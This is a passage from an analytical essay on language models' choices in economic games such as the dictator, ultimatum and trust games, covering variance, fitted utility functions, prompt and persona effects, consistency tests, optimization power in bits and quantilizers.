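where x is the money the player keeps and γ is how strongly they want to follow the norm. In a dictator game with $100 and a norm of $50, the best gift is 50 − 1/(2γ), or zero if that is negative. Someone with γ = 0.02 gives $25, and someone with γ = 0.01 gives nothing. If gifts have to be in whole dollars, everyone with γ above 1 gives exactly $50. All of these people agree about the norm, and they still produce a wide histogram.

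Hypothetical dollars might count for very little in a model's choice. The norm of splitting evenly would then be the only influence on the gift, and every gift would be $50. People who play for hypothetical money also cluster around the even split, which fits this idea.

Some evidence suggests that tuning pushes models towards approved behaviour. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared how well 120 pairs of base and tuned models predict people's decisions. In games with several rounds, where people retaliate and bluff, the base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In one-shot games, the tuned model did better about four times as often as the base model. Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning shifts predictions towards how people think they should act. However, they studied predictions of human choices,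 which can differ from the choices a model makes when it plays.

Approval does not explain narrow choices in general, though it may explain why a model settles on an even $50 split in the dictator game. Models' choices vary just as little in some games where their usual choice is not the approved one. In the ultimatum game, the norm is for responders to reject unfair offers, yet GPT-4o accepted $1 in all 100 sessions. Some recent GPT models also seem to defect nearly every time in the prisoner's dilemma, which few people would call the approved move.

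### Inside one model

Looking at a model's internal activity can show whether a gift is an isolated stock answer or depends on something more general. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined Llama-3.1-8B this way in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*. Without a persona, the model gave away 46.4% of the money on average. It gave 49.1% when the prompt described it as generous and 22.1% when the prompt described it as selfish.

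The generous and selfish prompts differed by one word. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, to find the 2,048 features that differed most between the two prompts. Some were linked to words such as "split" and "equal", and others to words such as "zero" and "minimal".

They then changed the features directly. While the model read the generous prompt, they set the features that were more active in tasks requiring several steps of reasoning to their values under the selfish prompt. Average giving fell by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points when they made the same change to an equally large random group of the unclassified features.

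The effect also carried over to other games. Zhang and colleagues combined the features into a single adjustment that could push the model towards generosity or selfishness. As investor in the trust game, the model normally sent 16.4% of its money. It sent 43.2% when pushed towards generosity and 2.8% when pushed towards selfishness. The adjustment barely changed the model's numerical answers to three reasoning puzzles, so it did not simply raise or lower every number.

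This is good evidence that the dictator gift isn't just a stock answer to one familiar question. It doesn't show whether the model has a preference or is reporting a norm, because either could depend on the same features. The researchers found these features by comparing the words "generous" and "selfish", so the features may represent how a generous or selfish person would behave. The low default investment in the trust game is also a reason to doubt that the model has one fixed level of generosity.

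### Changing the wording

Repeating one prompt measures only part of the variation that a model can produce. For a set of prompts that a researcher uses equally often,

total variance = average variance within each prompt + variance between the prompts' averages.

Thirty sessions with the same prompt measure the first part and leave out the second.

A model's choices can vary much more between versions of a prompt than between runs of the same prompt. Bin Tareaf swapped the order in which the prompt listed the two moves in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, without changing the wording or payoffs. Qwen3-14B's cooperation fell by 58 percentage points, from 85% to 27%, and Llama-3.1's fell by 40 points. In the original order, Qwen3-14B's average cooperation had a standard deviation of only 8 points across runs. If half of the runs had used each order, the difference between the orders alone would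 have produced a standard deviation of 29 points.

Which move comes first should not affect an agent that maximizes a score based on the payoffs. Qwen3-14B looked fairly consistent, but much of its cooperation depended on a detail with no bearing on the game. Most changes to such details had no such effect. Bin Tareaf found significant shifts in 8 of 71 comparisons where the prompt presented the same information in a different form, and in 56 of 111 where he changed something more substantial, such as the persona or the group size. Two models that otherwise cooperated in every round never cooperated when told that they were self-interested.

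*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* reports how often a persona significantly changed the average choice in the one-shot games, based on tests of each of the four models in each of the five roles.

| Change to the prompt | Share of comparisons with a significant change |
|---|---|
| All personas | 35.7% |
| Personas based on occupation | 48.3% |
| Personas based on gender, age, education or ethnicity | 26.3% |
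| Multiple-choice answers instead of an open number | 55.0% |

Personas mattered most for responders in the ultimatum game, where 51.8% of the comparisons changed significantly, and least in the public goods game, at 12.5%. In the multiple-choice version, the model picked from 21 evenly spaced amounts. This format kept the rules almost the same but changed more than half of the averages.

These percentages measure how often an average moved, not how far. They also partly reflect the models' low variance. If a model gives $50 in every session by default and $49 in every session with a persona, a statistical test will find a clear difference, even though it is only a dollar. If a model's choices varied more, its average could shift by several dollars without the difference being statistically significant.

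### Reproducing the human range

If one prompt gives one answer, many different prompts might give a range of answers. Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025), in *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, tested this idea with the ultimatum game. They built 1,000 personas from survey data on real Americans, including measures of each person's altruism, trust and attitude to risk. They set the temperature to zero to minimize randomness in sampling.

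Personas with the full set of traits reduced the distance between GPT-4o's choices and those of real people by 69% for responders but only 18% for proposers. Without a persona, Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always offered 40 coins out of 100. With personas, its offers clustered sharply around 50, so a thousand different descriptions mostly shifted its most common offer instead of spreading the offers out. Kitadai and colleagues note that the survey data and the human game choices came from different groups of people, so they could not check whether a model given a person's traits made the same choice as that person.

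Models do not always follow a persona fully. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) includes a small test of four recent models in the ultimatum game, with 10 simulated games per condition. Proposers with a "selfless" belief should have kept no more than 30% of the money, but they did not consistently stay within that limit.

A more direct method is to search for prompts that produce particular choices. In *AI Behavioral Science*, a set of slides on their work with these games, Mei, Xie and colleagues describe varying the system prompt (the standing instruction that comes before the rules of the game) until a model's choices cover the human range. The model gives 70% as dictator when the prompt calls it "naturally generous", 50% when the prompt emphasizes fairness and balance, and 30% when the prompt describes a decisive person who puts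 their own benefit first. The researchers then use the words in successful prompts to study what might motivate people who make the same choices.

This method shows that a model can make a wide range of choices, which a single default prompt would not reveal. It is much weaker evidence that the model resembles a human population, because the researchers choose the prompts for the answers they produce. If a researcher had one prompt that produced each possible gift, they could reproduce any histogram by using each prompt the right number of times, even if the model always gave the same answer to the same prompt.

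The survey experiment by Suchecki and Florès shows that a model's answers can have a realistic overall spread and still vary too little among people of the same type. Across the 14,000 personas, Gemini's answers had about 89% of the variance of the human answers, and GPT-5-mini's about 64%. But the persona explained around 70% of the variance in the models' answers, compared with 19% for people. Two people of the same age, country and values often disagree, but a model given their shared description usually gives the same answer for both.

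### What low variance could still show

The explanations with the most support are chat tuning and the uneven comparison of one model with many people. Counting each model as one player removes much of the difference in spread between the models' choices and the human distribution, and chat tuning can explain why some models vary even less than one person probably does. Temperature explains little at the usual settings. None of these explanations requires the model to pursue a goal, so low variance alone is very weak evidence of optimization.

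In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, DeepSeek-V3 always contributed half of its $20 in the public goods game, which maximizes neither its own payoff nor the group's. It also opened exactly half of the boxes in the bomb risk game, where opening half happens to maximize average earnings.

High variance in a model's choices is more informative than low variance, because a player who exactly maximizes a fixed score cannot keep switching between options with different scores. GPT-4 sometimes opens 50 boxes in the bomb risk game and sometimes 99, so it is not exactly maximizing its average earnings. But a maximizer can vary its choices among options with equal scores. In the dictator game, for example, every gift leaves the combined payoff the same, so a player maximizing that payoff could give any amount.

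Low variance becomes useful once a researcher has decided in advance which choice is best. If c is the model's choice and c* is the best choice, then

average of (c − c*)² = variance of c + (average of c − c*)².

A model is a strong optimizer only if both terms on the right are small. DeepSeek's variance in the public goods game was zero, but its average choice was $10 away from the best choice under either payoff.

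The best choice should also differ between versions of the game, because otherwise a model that always gives the same answer can match it by luck. For a player who cares only about average earnings, adding a second bomb to the 100 boxes lowers the best number to open from 50 to 33. With two bombs and $1 a box, opening 33 earns $14.74 on average, compared with $12.37 for opening 50. A model that always opened 50 in both versions would probably be following a rule of taking half. If it switched from 50 to 33, and did so however the game was worded, its low variance would be much better evidence that it was maximizing average earnings.

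## What the choices maximize, if anything

Economists often infer a utility function, a formula that scores every outcome, from a player's choices. They look for the formula whose highest-scoring choices come closest to what the player did, without having to assume that the player calculates anything. Mei and colleagues did this for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the MobLab players, and concluded that both chatbots act as if they maximize an even average of their own payoff and their partner's.

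Their formula has one unknown, the own-payoff weight b:

utility = b × own payoff + (1 − b) × partner payoff.

A selfish player has b = 1, and a player who cares only about the partner has b = 0. At b = 0.5, a dollar for the partner counts as much as a dollar for oneself.

For each value of b, the researchers calculated what every possible choice would earn on average against a randomly drawn human partner. The highest result is the best attainable utility, and the error of a choice is

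(1 − utility of the choice / best attainable utility)².

GPT-4 gives away $50 in the dictator game. If b is 0.6, that gift has a utility of 50, while giving nothing has a utility of 60. The gift falls short by a sixth, which is squared to give an error of about 0.03. If b is 1, the gift falls short by half and the error is 0.25.

The researchers averaged these errors over seven roles, leaving out the bomb risk game because it has no partner. The average error was lowest at b = 0.5 for both chatbots and at b = 0.6 for people. But the error changes little between those two values. For GPT-4 it rounds to 0.03 at both, and for people it falls from 0.05 at b = 0.5 to 0.04 at b = 0.6.

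### Games in which b = 0.5 fits everyone

With b = 0.5, the utility of a dictator gift of g dollars is

0.5 × (100 − g) + 0.5 × g = 50.

When b is 0.5, every gift is worth the same, so every player has zero error, including GPT-4, a person who keeps everything and a program that picks amounts at random. The best gift is $0 for any b above 0.5 and $100 for any b below it, so no value of b makes $50 better than all other gifts.

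The same thing happens to the banker in the trust game, who only moves money between two players, and, less obviously, in the public goods game. There, each contributed dollar costs the contributor a net 50 cents and gives each of the other three players 50 cents. Mei and colleagues count the other players' average payoff, not their total, so at b = 0.5 the loss and the gain cancel out. A player who cared equally about all four people would contribute everything.

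In three of the seven roles, b = 0.5 fits any player perfectly, which pulls the average towards 0.5. If those roles are excluded and the other four are weighted equally, GPT-4's error is about 0.06 at both 0.5 and 0.6, while GPT-3.5's error is lower at 0.6 than at 0.5, as it is for people. The published contrast between chatbots at 0.5 and people at 0.6 therefore depends heavily on the three excluded roles.

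The four remaining roles are a better test, because b = 0.5 makes some choices better than others.

| Role | Best choice if b = 0.5 | What GPT-4 did |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, round one | Cooperate | Cooperated 92% of the time |
| Ultimatum proposer | Make an offer that almost everyone accepts | Offered $50, which 92% of people would accept |
| Ultimatum responder | Accept every offer | Most often accepted $1, but often demanded $50 |
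| Trust game investor | Send all $100 | Usually sent $50 and never more |

Maximizing the combined payoff is a good description of how GPT-4 opens the prisoner's dilemma. It is a poor description of how GPT-4 invests, and this is its clearest failure. If the investor sends x dollars, the two players end up with a total of 100 + 2x dollars, or $300 if the investor sends everything. GPT-4's investments produced a total of about $192 on average, so it gave up more than a third of the maximum. No value of b brings its error in this role below 0.13.

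### A formula that favours even splits

Mei and colleagues also tried a formula in which the division of the money matters:

utility = (b × √own payoff + (1 − b) × √partner payoff)².

Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, here with exponent r = 1/2. Setting r = 1 gives the first formula. Because of the square roots, an extra dollar adds less utility when it goes to a player who already has a lot, so lopsided divisions score poorly.

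In the dictator game with b = 0.5, the formula becomes

25 + ½√(g(100 − g)).

Giving nothing scores 25, a gift of $26 scores about 47, and $50 gets the highest score, 50. The best gift for any other b is

100(1 − b)² / (b² + (1 − b)²),

which is about $31 for b = 0.6 and $16 for b = 0.7. The average human gift of about $26 would be best for someone with b near 0.63.

GPT-4's $50 gifts fit this formula exactly, but many other formulas also have their maximum at an even split. A stricter check is to keep b at 0.5 and predict what GPT-4 will do in another role. After a $50 investment, the banker and the investor have $200 between them, and the formula predicts that the banker will return $50 so that each ends with $100. GPT-4 returned $89 on average, which is more generous than its dictator gifts predict and would be the best choice for a banker with b near 0.40.

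The error measure barely reflects this failure. A return of $89 has a utility of about 96 out of a possible 100, and the square of that 4% shortfall is less than 0.002. A choice can therefore be $39 away from the best one and still have an error that rounds to zero. Also reporting the distance in dollars between the actual and predicted choices would help readers judge whether the formula predicts behaviour.

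The formula also predicts choices in games that nobody had played when the weight was fitted. If the experimenter triples every dollar given away, a player who follows this formula with b = 0.5 gives $75. None of the players considered earlier for the tripled game would give that amount.

### Why the ultimatum game needs envy

GPT-4 also offered $50 as ultimatum proposer, but that offer is profitable as well as fair, so it is much weaker evidence of GPT-4's goal than the dictator gift. With the first formula, GPT-4's error as proposer rounds to zero at every weight from 0.6 to 1.

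When the responder rejects an offer, both players lose money, so accepting every offer is best for any b from 0 to 1. No weight in that range explains why some people reject low offers or why GPT-4 demands $50.

The fitting procedure still returns b = 1, complete selfishness, for both people and chatbots. A responder who turns down $20 out of $100 loses $20, while the proposer loses $80. Counting only the responder's loss makes the rejection look like a smaller mistake, so the best fit gives the proposer's loss no weight. As a result, people who give up their own money to punish a low offer appear perfectly selfish.

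Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, used a formula that can explain rejections. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed it in 1999:

utility = own payoff − α × (partner's lead) − β × (own lead).

A player's lead is how far they are ahead, or zero if they are not ahead. The parameter α measures envy, the dislike of having less than the partner, and β measures guilt, the dislike of having more.

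In the dictator game, each dollar given costs the dictator one dollar and shrinks the lead by two. Giving is therefore worthwhile up to the even split if β is above 0.5, and not worthwhile at all if it is below. A responder accepts an offer of s dollars out of $100, for s up to 50, if

s ≥ 100α / (1 + 2α).

The lowest acceptable offer is $25 for α = 0.5 and $33 for α = 1, and it approaches $50 only as α grows without limit. By this formula, GPT-4's two usual answers as responder in the 2023 experiment imply almost no envy in some sessions ($1) and unlimited envy in others ($50). Even without the formula, those answers are hard to reconcile with a single stable preference.

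Ross and colleagues asked nine models to play both roles with different sums of money, sampling 100 answers in each setting. Six models passed a test of working out what each player would receive. Their fitted guilt was generally higher than people's and their envy lower, meaning they made generous offers and accepted poor ones. One exception, Llama 2 13B, rejected every offer, so its fitted envy was too large to plot. Most models did not behave consistently across settings.

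The guilt estimates come from offers in the ultimatum game, which can reflect caution about rejection as well as guilt. The same model's gifts in the dictator game, where the recipient can't reject them, would help separate the two.

### What a player pursues, and how sharply

A model may pursue the same goal as a person but do so more reliably, or it may pursue a different goal. Mei and colleagues also estimated b with a logit model, in which better choices are more likely but not certain. The probability of a choice is proportional to e raised to the power of its utility. For a dictator gift of g dollars and the first utility formula, this means

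probability of g ∝ e^((1 − 2b)g).

The estimates are b = 0.517 for people, 0.509 for GPT-3.5 and 0.500 for GPT-4. They imply strange gifts, although they look precise and rank the players in a plausible order of generosity.

With b = 0.517, each gift is about 3% less likely than a gift one dollar smaller, and the average gift is about $26. This matches the human average because the best-fitting b in this model always reproduces the average. The rest of the distribution does not match. The model implies that about 3% of people give nothing and fewer than 1% give exactly $50, but in the MobLab data about a third give nothing and about a fifth give exactly $50.

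The mismatch is even larger for GPT-4. At b = 0.500, all gifts from $0 to $100 are equally likely under the fitted model. Such gifts would average $50, which is why the estimate comes out at 0.500. But GPT-4 gave exactly $50 every time, and the fitted model assigns that gift a probability of about 1%.

The usual logit model has another parameter, the choice precision λ:

probability of choice k = e^(λ × utility of k) / sum of e^(λ × utility of j) over all choices j.

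The weight b describes what the player pursues, and λ describes how consistently the player pursues it. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random. As λ grows, the player chooses the options with the highest utility more often, and at a very large λ nearly always does.

Mei and colleagues left λ out, which is the same as setting it to 1. That might seem harmless, but it makes the estimate of b depend on the unit of money. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player $300 and gives the partner $400 more, so the model says that

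ln(chance of cooperating / chance of defecting) = λ × (400 − 700b).

With λ = 1, GPT-4's 92% cooperation gives b = 0.568 and people's 45% gives b = 0.572, the same as the published estimates. If the payoffs were measured in hundreds of dollars instead, the same choices would give 0.23 for GPT-4 and 0.60 for people. Changing the unit therefore makes GPT-4 look far more altruistic than people instead of almost exactly as selfish.

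Adding λ fixes the problem with units, but one dictator game isn't enough to estimate both parameters. With the first utility formula, the distribution of gifts depends only on λ × (2b − 1), so the human average determines only this product, which is about 0.034. The three combinations in the table predict exactly the same gifts in the ordinary game, but different gifts when the experimenter triples each dollar given away.

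| Own-payoff weight b | Precision λ | Average gift, ordinary game | Average gift, tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.034 | $26 | $26 |
| 0.6 | 0.17 | $26 | $91 |
| 0.517 | 1 | $26 | $99 |

A purely selfish player who makes many mistakes can look just like a fairly generous one who makes few. The selfish player has no reason to respond when giving becomes more effective, while the other two give away nearly everything. (Real people would probably do neither, because this formula always favours one extreme or the other.)

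A low λ for a whole population can also reflect differences in what people want rather than imprecise choices. Suppose every person maximizes perfectly, but some care only about themselves and others want an even split. In a model with a single b, their different choices count as imprecision, so the estimated λ is low.

For GPT-4's dictator gifts, the square-root formula can produce a peak at $50, but the first formula can't with any b or λ. With b = 0.5, the square-root formula gives gifts clustered around $50 with a standard deviation of roughly 10/√λ dollars, or $10 if λ = 1. λ would have to be nearly 600 for thirty identical gifts in a row to have even a 5% chance.

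A high λ is evidence of precise maximizing only if the same utility function keeps predicting the model's choices when the payoffs change. A model that only repeats an even split would also get a high λ.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) estimated a precision parameter by asking Qwen3-4B to choose between a sure amount and a gamble, varying both amounts and the chance of winning. For example, a 10% chance of $100 is worth $10 on average, so a player who maximizes average earnings prefers it to a sure $5 but not to a sure $15. With its reasoning mode on, the model switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble at about the point where the gamble's average payoff equaled the sure amount.

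A model that always gambled, or always took the sure money, could not have produced that pattern. But the precise maximizing depended on the prompt. When Tak and colleagues told the model to act as if it were afraid, it almost never gambled, no matter how good the odds were. These choices also involved no partner, so we can't learn from them how much weight the model gives to other people.

### Changing the price of giving

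Andreoni and Miller tested their students' generosity in a similar way, by varying how much a gift was worth to the recipient. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied the method to GPT-3.5 Turbo in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*. The model made 25 decisions in each of 100 trials, with separate tests for risk, waiting, food and sharing with another person.

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* repeated the tests of risk and sharing with four newer models. In each round of the sharing test, the model divided 100 points between itself and another player, and a point could be worth more to one than to the other. The paper tested whether any fixed ranking of outcomes could explain all 25 choices.

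Suppose a player divides 100 points with a recipient. In one round, a point is worth $1 to the player and $2 to the recipient. The player keeps 90 points, so the player gets $90 and the recipient gets $20. In a later round, a point is worth $2 to the player and $1 to the recipient. The player keeps 10 points, so the player gets $20 and the recipient gets $90.

The player chose the $90 and $20 division in the first round and the $20 and $90 division in the second. These choices contradict each other, because in each round the player could have had the other division for 65 points, with 35 left over.

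The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how serious such contradictions are. It is the largest share of each budget that a researcher can count as available without finding a contradiction. A player with no contradictions scores 1, and the player in the example scores 0.65.

The table gives the average scores for sharing. In the baseline, the models answered one round at a time with the earlier rounds still in the conversation.

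| Model | Baseline | All 25 rounds in one prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |

Average scores in comparable human experiments range from 0.860 to 0.967, so GPT-4o and DeepSeek were at least as consistent as people in every format. The two smaller models became less consistent when the format changed. Simulated players who chose at random scored significantly lower than all four models in the baseline, so the test could detect random choice.

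As in the human experiments, the scores do not show what the models were maximizing. Even changing prices can't distinguish giving half of the points from maximizing the product of the two payoffs, because both lead to the same choice at any price.

Giving the recipient money before an ordinary dictator game would distinguish a player who maximizes the product of the final payoffs from one who simply gives away half of the money. If the recipient already has $40 and the dictator divides $100, the first player gives $30, so that both end with $70, while the second still gives $50.

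In the baseline, the model's choices might also have been highly consistent because its earlier answers were in the conversation and it repeated their pattern. Putting all 25 rounds in one prompt doesn't rule this out, because the model still writes its answers in order and each can depend on the earlier ones. Asking about each round in a separate session would show whether the model has the same preferences without access to its earlier answers.

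None of the personas tested changed the consistency scores significantly, although personas had often changed the average choice in the one-shot games. Telling a model that it is a mathematician or a legislator may therefore affect which outcomes its choices favor more than how consistent those choices are, but the two results come from different tasks.

Tak and colleagues found that models that do not reason before answering often violated basic rules of consistent choice, and argued that it makes little sense to use them in economic settings. GPT-4o's nearly perfect budget scores do not refute this, because a model can divide points consistently within one conversation and still choose inconsistently among gambles.

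### Paying responders to reject

Famous games are also imperfect tests of maximizing because a model may have read what people usually do in them. Bin Tareaf therefore changed some payoffs in SILICA so that the familiar behaviour was no longer the profitable one. In the changed ultimatum game, a responder who rejects an offer receives 40 points instead of nothing. A responder who maximizes its own payoff should reject every offer below 40 and accept every offer above it.

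Human responders often reject offers below about a third of the sum. A model that had memorized this threshold would make the same choice as an own-payoff maximizer on most offers, such as rejecting 20 points and accepting 50. Their choices could differ only on offers between about 30 and 40 points.

At first the models made their own offers, and seven of the nine models that Bin Tareaf examined never made one in that range. He then gave all twelve models fixed offers of 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points, both with and without the payment for rejection. The fixed offers show a model's acceptance threshold regardless of how generous its proposers are.

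Only R1-Distill, a small reasoning-trained model, put its threshold where the payment requires. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 points in more than 95% of games and accepted 40 and above. The other eleven did not:

- Two moved their thresholds in the right direction but not to the right place. Qwen3-14B, for instance, went from 25 to 33.
- Two moved them the wrong way. Qwen2.5-14B went from 33 down to 10, so it became more willing to accept low offers just when rejecting them had become profitable.
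- Three did not move their thresholds at all.
- Three never showed a clear threshold in the changed game. One of these, Qwen3-8B, accepted every offer in both versions, even taking 10 points when it could have had a sure 40.
- Qwen3-32B had no threshold in the ordinary game and acquired one at about 30 in the changed game. It rejected 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which is close to what people do and costs it 7 or 3 points each time.

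Just counting profitable choices would have hidden most of this. A model that rejected every offer would make the profitable choice on six of the nine, or 67%, while the median model did so only 61% of the time. Bin Tareaf therefore relies on the thresholds rather than the overall score.

R1-Distill's result is the best evidence here that a model's choice followed the payoffs rather than a familiar rule. But it comes from one small model and one payment size. If the payment were 20 or 60 points, a maximizer's threshold should change to match.

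Bin Tareaf interprets Qwen3-8B's acceptance of every offer as a failure to respond to the situation, but it could also reflect maximizing the two players' combined payoff. He does not state what the proposer receives after a rejection. If the proposer receives nothing, accepting gives the players 100 points in total and rejecting gives them only 40, so accepting every offer, even one of 10 points, maximizes the total. Qwen3-8B also cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma and contributed everything in the public goods game, which is consistent with maximizing the combined payoff.

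A rule of always being agreeable fits those choices as well as a concern for the combined payoff does. A version of the game in which both players receive a large payment after a rejection, say 60 points each, would help distinguish the two. Rejecting would then give the higher combined payoff, but an agreeable model would still accept. The model switches almost entirely to defection when asked to reason step by step, which is already some evidence against a stable concern for the combined payoff.

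The changed prisoner's dilemma gave a clearer example of behaviour that payoffs don't explain. Bin Tareaf made cooperation the better move in every round, whatever the partner did. Qwen3-32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. Defecting at the end is a well-known strategy in the ordinary game, but in this version it only lost points.

### How a satisficer would choose

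A satisficer's choices should stay the same while the payoffs improve, and change only when its usual option no longer passes its threshold. The order of the options should also matter, because a satisficer stops at the first acceptable one.

Suppose a player chooses from a list of divisions, each of which gives both players the same amount. The table shows which division each of three kinds of player would choose if they considered the options in order. The satisficer wants at least $40 for each player.

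| Options, in order | Maximizer | Satisficer | Always takes the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 each, $80 each | $80 | $50 | $50 |
| $80 each, $50 each | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| $30 each, $50 each, $80 each | $80 | $50 | $30 |

The maximizer finds the $80 option wherever it is. The satisficer misses it when an acceptable option comes earlier, but it does not accept $30. Without the third row, a satisficer would look the same as a player who takes whatever comes first.

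Neither Mei and colleagues nor Bin Tareaf ran this kind of test, and the budget experiments did not include one. Some of their results are compatible with satisficing. For example, Qwen3-14B's cooperation fell sharply when Bin Tareaf reversed the order of the two moves, as it might if the model took the first acceptable move. But a preference for one position in the list would have the same effect.

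The three models that kept the same acceptance thresholds when rejection began to earn points could also be satisficing. A responder who considers the offer first and finds 25 points good enough has no reason to work out what rejecting it would earn. But the models would give the same answers if they had memorized a rule of accepting at least a quarter of the sum.

Doubling the sum to 200 points would show whether a responder's minimum is a fixed number of points or a fixed share of the sum. A satisficer with a minimum of 25 points would still accept 25, while a responder with a minimum of a quarter would reject anything below 50. A responder who maximizes its own payoff would accept any offer larger than the payment for rejecting it, whatever the sum.

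Even a well-designed list of options might fail to reveal that a model is satisficing. A language model has the whole prompt available before it writes an answer, so it need not consider the options from top to bottom. It could be settling for the first acceptable option it considers even if the order of the list makes no difference. Better evidence of satisficing would be that a model repeatedly passes over a clearly better option while its usual choice is worth more than some threshold, and starts to find the better option as soon as its usual choice drops below that threshold.

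## Turning a place in the human distribution into a measure of optimization strength

The own-payoff weight b and the choice precision λ describe a player's choices without comparing them with anyone else's. Optimization power, by contrast, depends on how many people in the reference distribution did at least as well as the player.

### From a share of people to bits

Yudkowsky set out the measure in 2008, in *Measuring Optimization Power*. He counts the possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved and divides by the total number. Reaching the second best of eight outcomes gives 2/8, or 1/4. These fractions can be extremely small, so he takes the base-2 logarithm of one over the fraction, which here is 2 bits.

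*Towards Measures of Optimisation* replaces the count with the probability of doing as well under a default distribution. If human choices are the default, then

optimization power = log₂(1 / share of people whose choice scores at least as well).

Each extra bit halves the share of people who do at least as well as the choice being measured. That share is half for a 1-bit choice, a quarter for a 2-bit choice, and about one in a thousand for a 10-bit choice.

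No published study seems to have calculated this for economic games, so the conversions in the table are original calculations. The dictator rows use the shares from Engel's meta-analysis, and the dilemma rows use the MobLab data of Mei and colleagues.

| Choice | Score | People who do at least as well | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator keeps everything | Own payoff | 36.11% | 1.47 |
| Dictator gives exactly half | Closeness to an even split | 16.74% | 2.58 |
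| Dictator gives exactly half | Partner payoff | At least 22.18% | At most 2.17 |
| Dictator gives everything | Partner payoff | 5.44% | 4.20 |
| Player cooperates in round one of the dilemma | Cooperativeness | 45.12% | 1.15 |
| Player defects in round one of the dilemma | Own payoff in that round | 54.88% | 0.87 |

The nearest published measure is the "optimization efficiency" in *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which compares five families of chatbots with the MobLab players. It is the squared shortfall from the best attainable utility, the same error that Mei and colleagues used. When the goal was only the player's own payoff (b = 1), the average error was 0.17 for people and 0.18 to 0.26 for the five flagship models. When the goal was only the partner's payoff (b = 0), it was 0.34 for people and 0.19 to 0.24 for the models.

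A shortfall measures how much value a player gave up, while bits measure how rare the result is, and the two can differ a lot. A player who defects in the first round of the dilemma has no shortfall in their own payoff for that round, but scores only 0.87 bits because most people defect too. In a game where 999 people earn $99 and one earns $100, the top earner scores about 10 bits for one extra dollar.

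### What a randomly chosen person scores

People who weren't trying to do well by a given score still get some bits for it. Suppose that no two people tie, and let u be the share of people who do at least as well as a randomly chosen person. Since that person is equally likely to be anywhere in the ranking, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average score is

∫₀¹ log₂(1/u) du = 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 bits.

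Keeping everything scores 1.47 bits, which is about the average score people would get in a game without ties. A single choice worth 2 or 3 bits isn't remarkable either, because a quarter of people score at least 2 bits and an eighth score at least 3.

Ties lower the average, because each person's score counts everyone tied with them as doing at least as well. In Engel's data, the large group that gives nothing lowers the average for own payoff to at most 0.92 bits. The dilemma has only two choices, and the average person scores about half a bit.

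The same averaging works for a model whose choices vary. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* defines the optimization power of an action as the average optimization power of its possible outcomes, and a model's choices can take the place of those outcomes. The next table shows this average for the first round of the dilemma, using the cooperation rates that Mei and colleagues and Xie and colleagues reported.

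| Player | Cooperation | Average bits, cooperativeness | Average bits, own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 45.1% | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.0% | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 91.7% | 1.05 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 1.08 | 0.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large 2 | 100% | 1.15 | 0 |
| A player who always defects | 0% | 0 | 0.87 |

Measured by cooperativeness, the models that always cooperated scored 0.63 bits more than the average person. This difference is tiny, but it is the largest possible in this game.

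A larger number of bits is easier to interpret by imagining someone who draws N human choices at random and copies the best one. In a game without ties, this person would average

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) / ln 2

bits, which comes to 4.2 for ten draws, 7.5 for a hundred and 10.8 for a thousand. A player who averages 7.5 bits is doing about as well as someone who can pick the best of a hundred people's answers.

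A commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that the measure ignores the number of trials. A player who tries a thousand options blindly and one who calculates the answer immediately get the same score for the same result. Bits therefore can't show how a model arrived at its choice, including whether it compared any options.

### Quantilizers

AI safety researchers have also used human actions as a reference. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which ranks the actions in a base distribution by a score and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the base distribution could be the actions people might take, weighted by how likely people are to take them. The agent would then be a compromise between a person and a maximizer.

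Write D(a) for the probability of action a in the base distribution. The quantilizer picks it with probability

Q(a) = D(a)/q

if the action is above the cut-off, and never picks it if it is below. An action exactly at the cut-off gets whatever probability is left. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes the two extremes. At q = 1 the agent simply imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it always takes the best action that the base distribution contains.

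Suppose a quantilizer plays the dictator game with Engel's human gifts as its base distribution and its own payoff as its score. With q = 0.5, it gives nothing 72% of the time (36.11/50) and otherwise makes one of the smallest gifts that people make. With q = 0.36 or q = 0.01, it gives nothing every time, so a researcher who saw only its gifts could not tell the mild optimizer from the extreme one.

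In a game without ties, q and bits are closely related. A quantilizer's choice is always in the top fraction q, so it scores at least log₂(1/q) bits, and on average

log₂(1/q) + 1.44.

When no choices tie, a quantilizer with q = 0.1, which picks at random from the top 10% of human choices, scores at least 3.3 bits and averages 4.8. In the dictator game, the same quantilizer would score only 1.47 bits when choices are ranked by own payoff, because 36% of people make the choice that pays them most.

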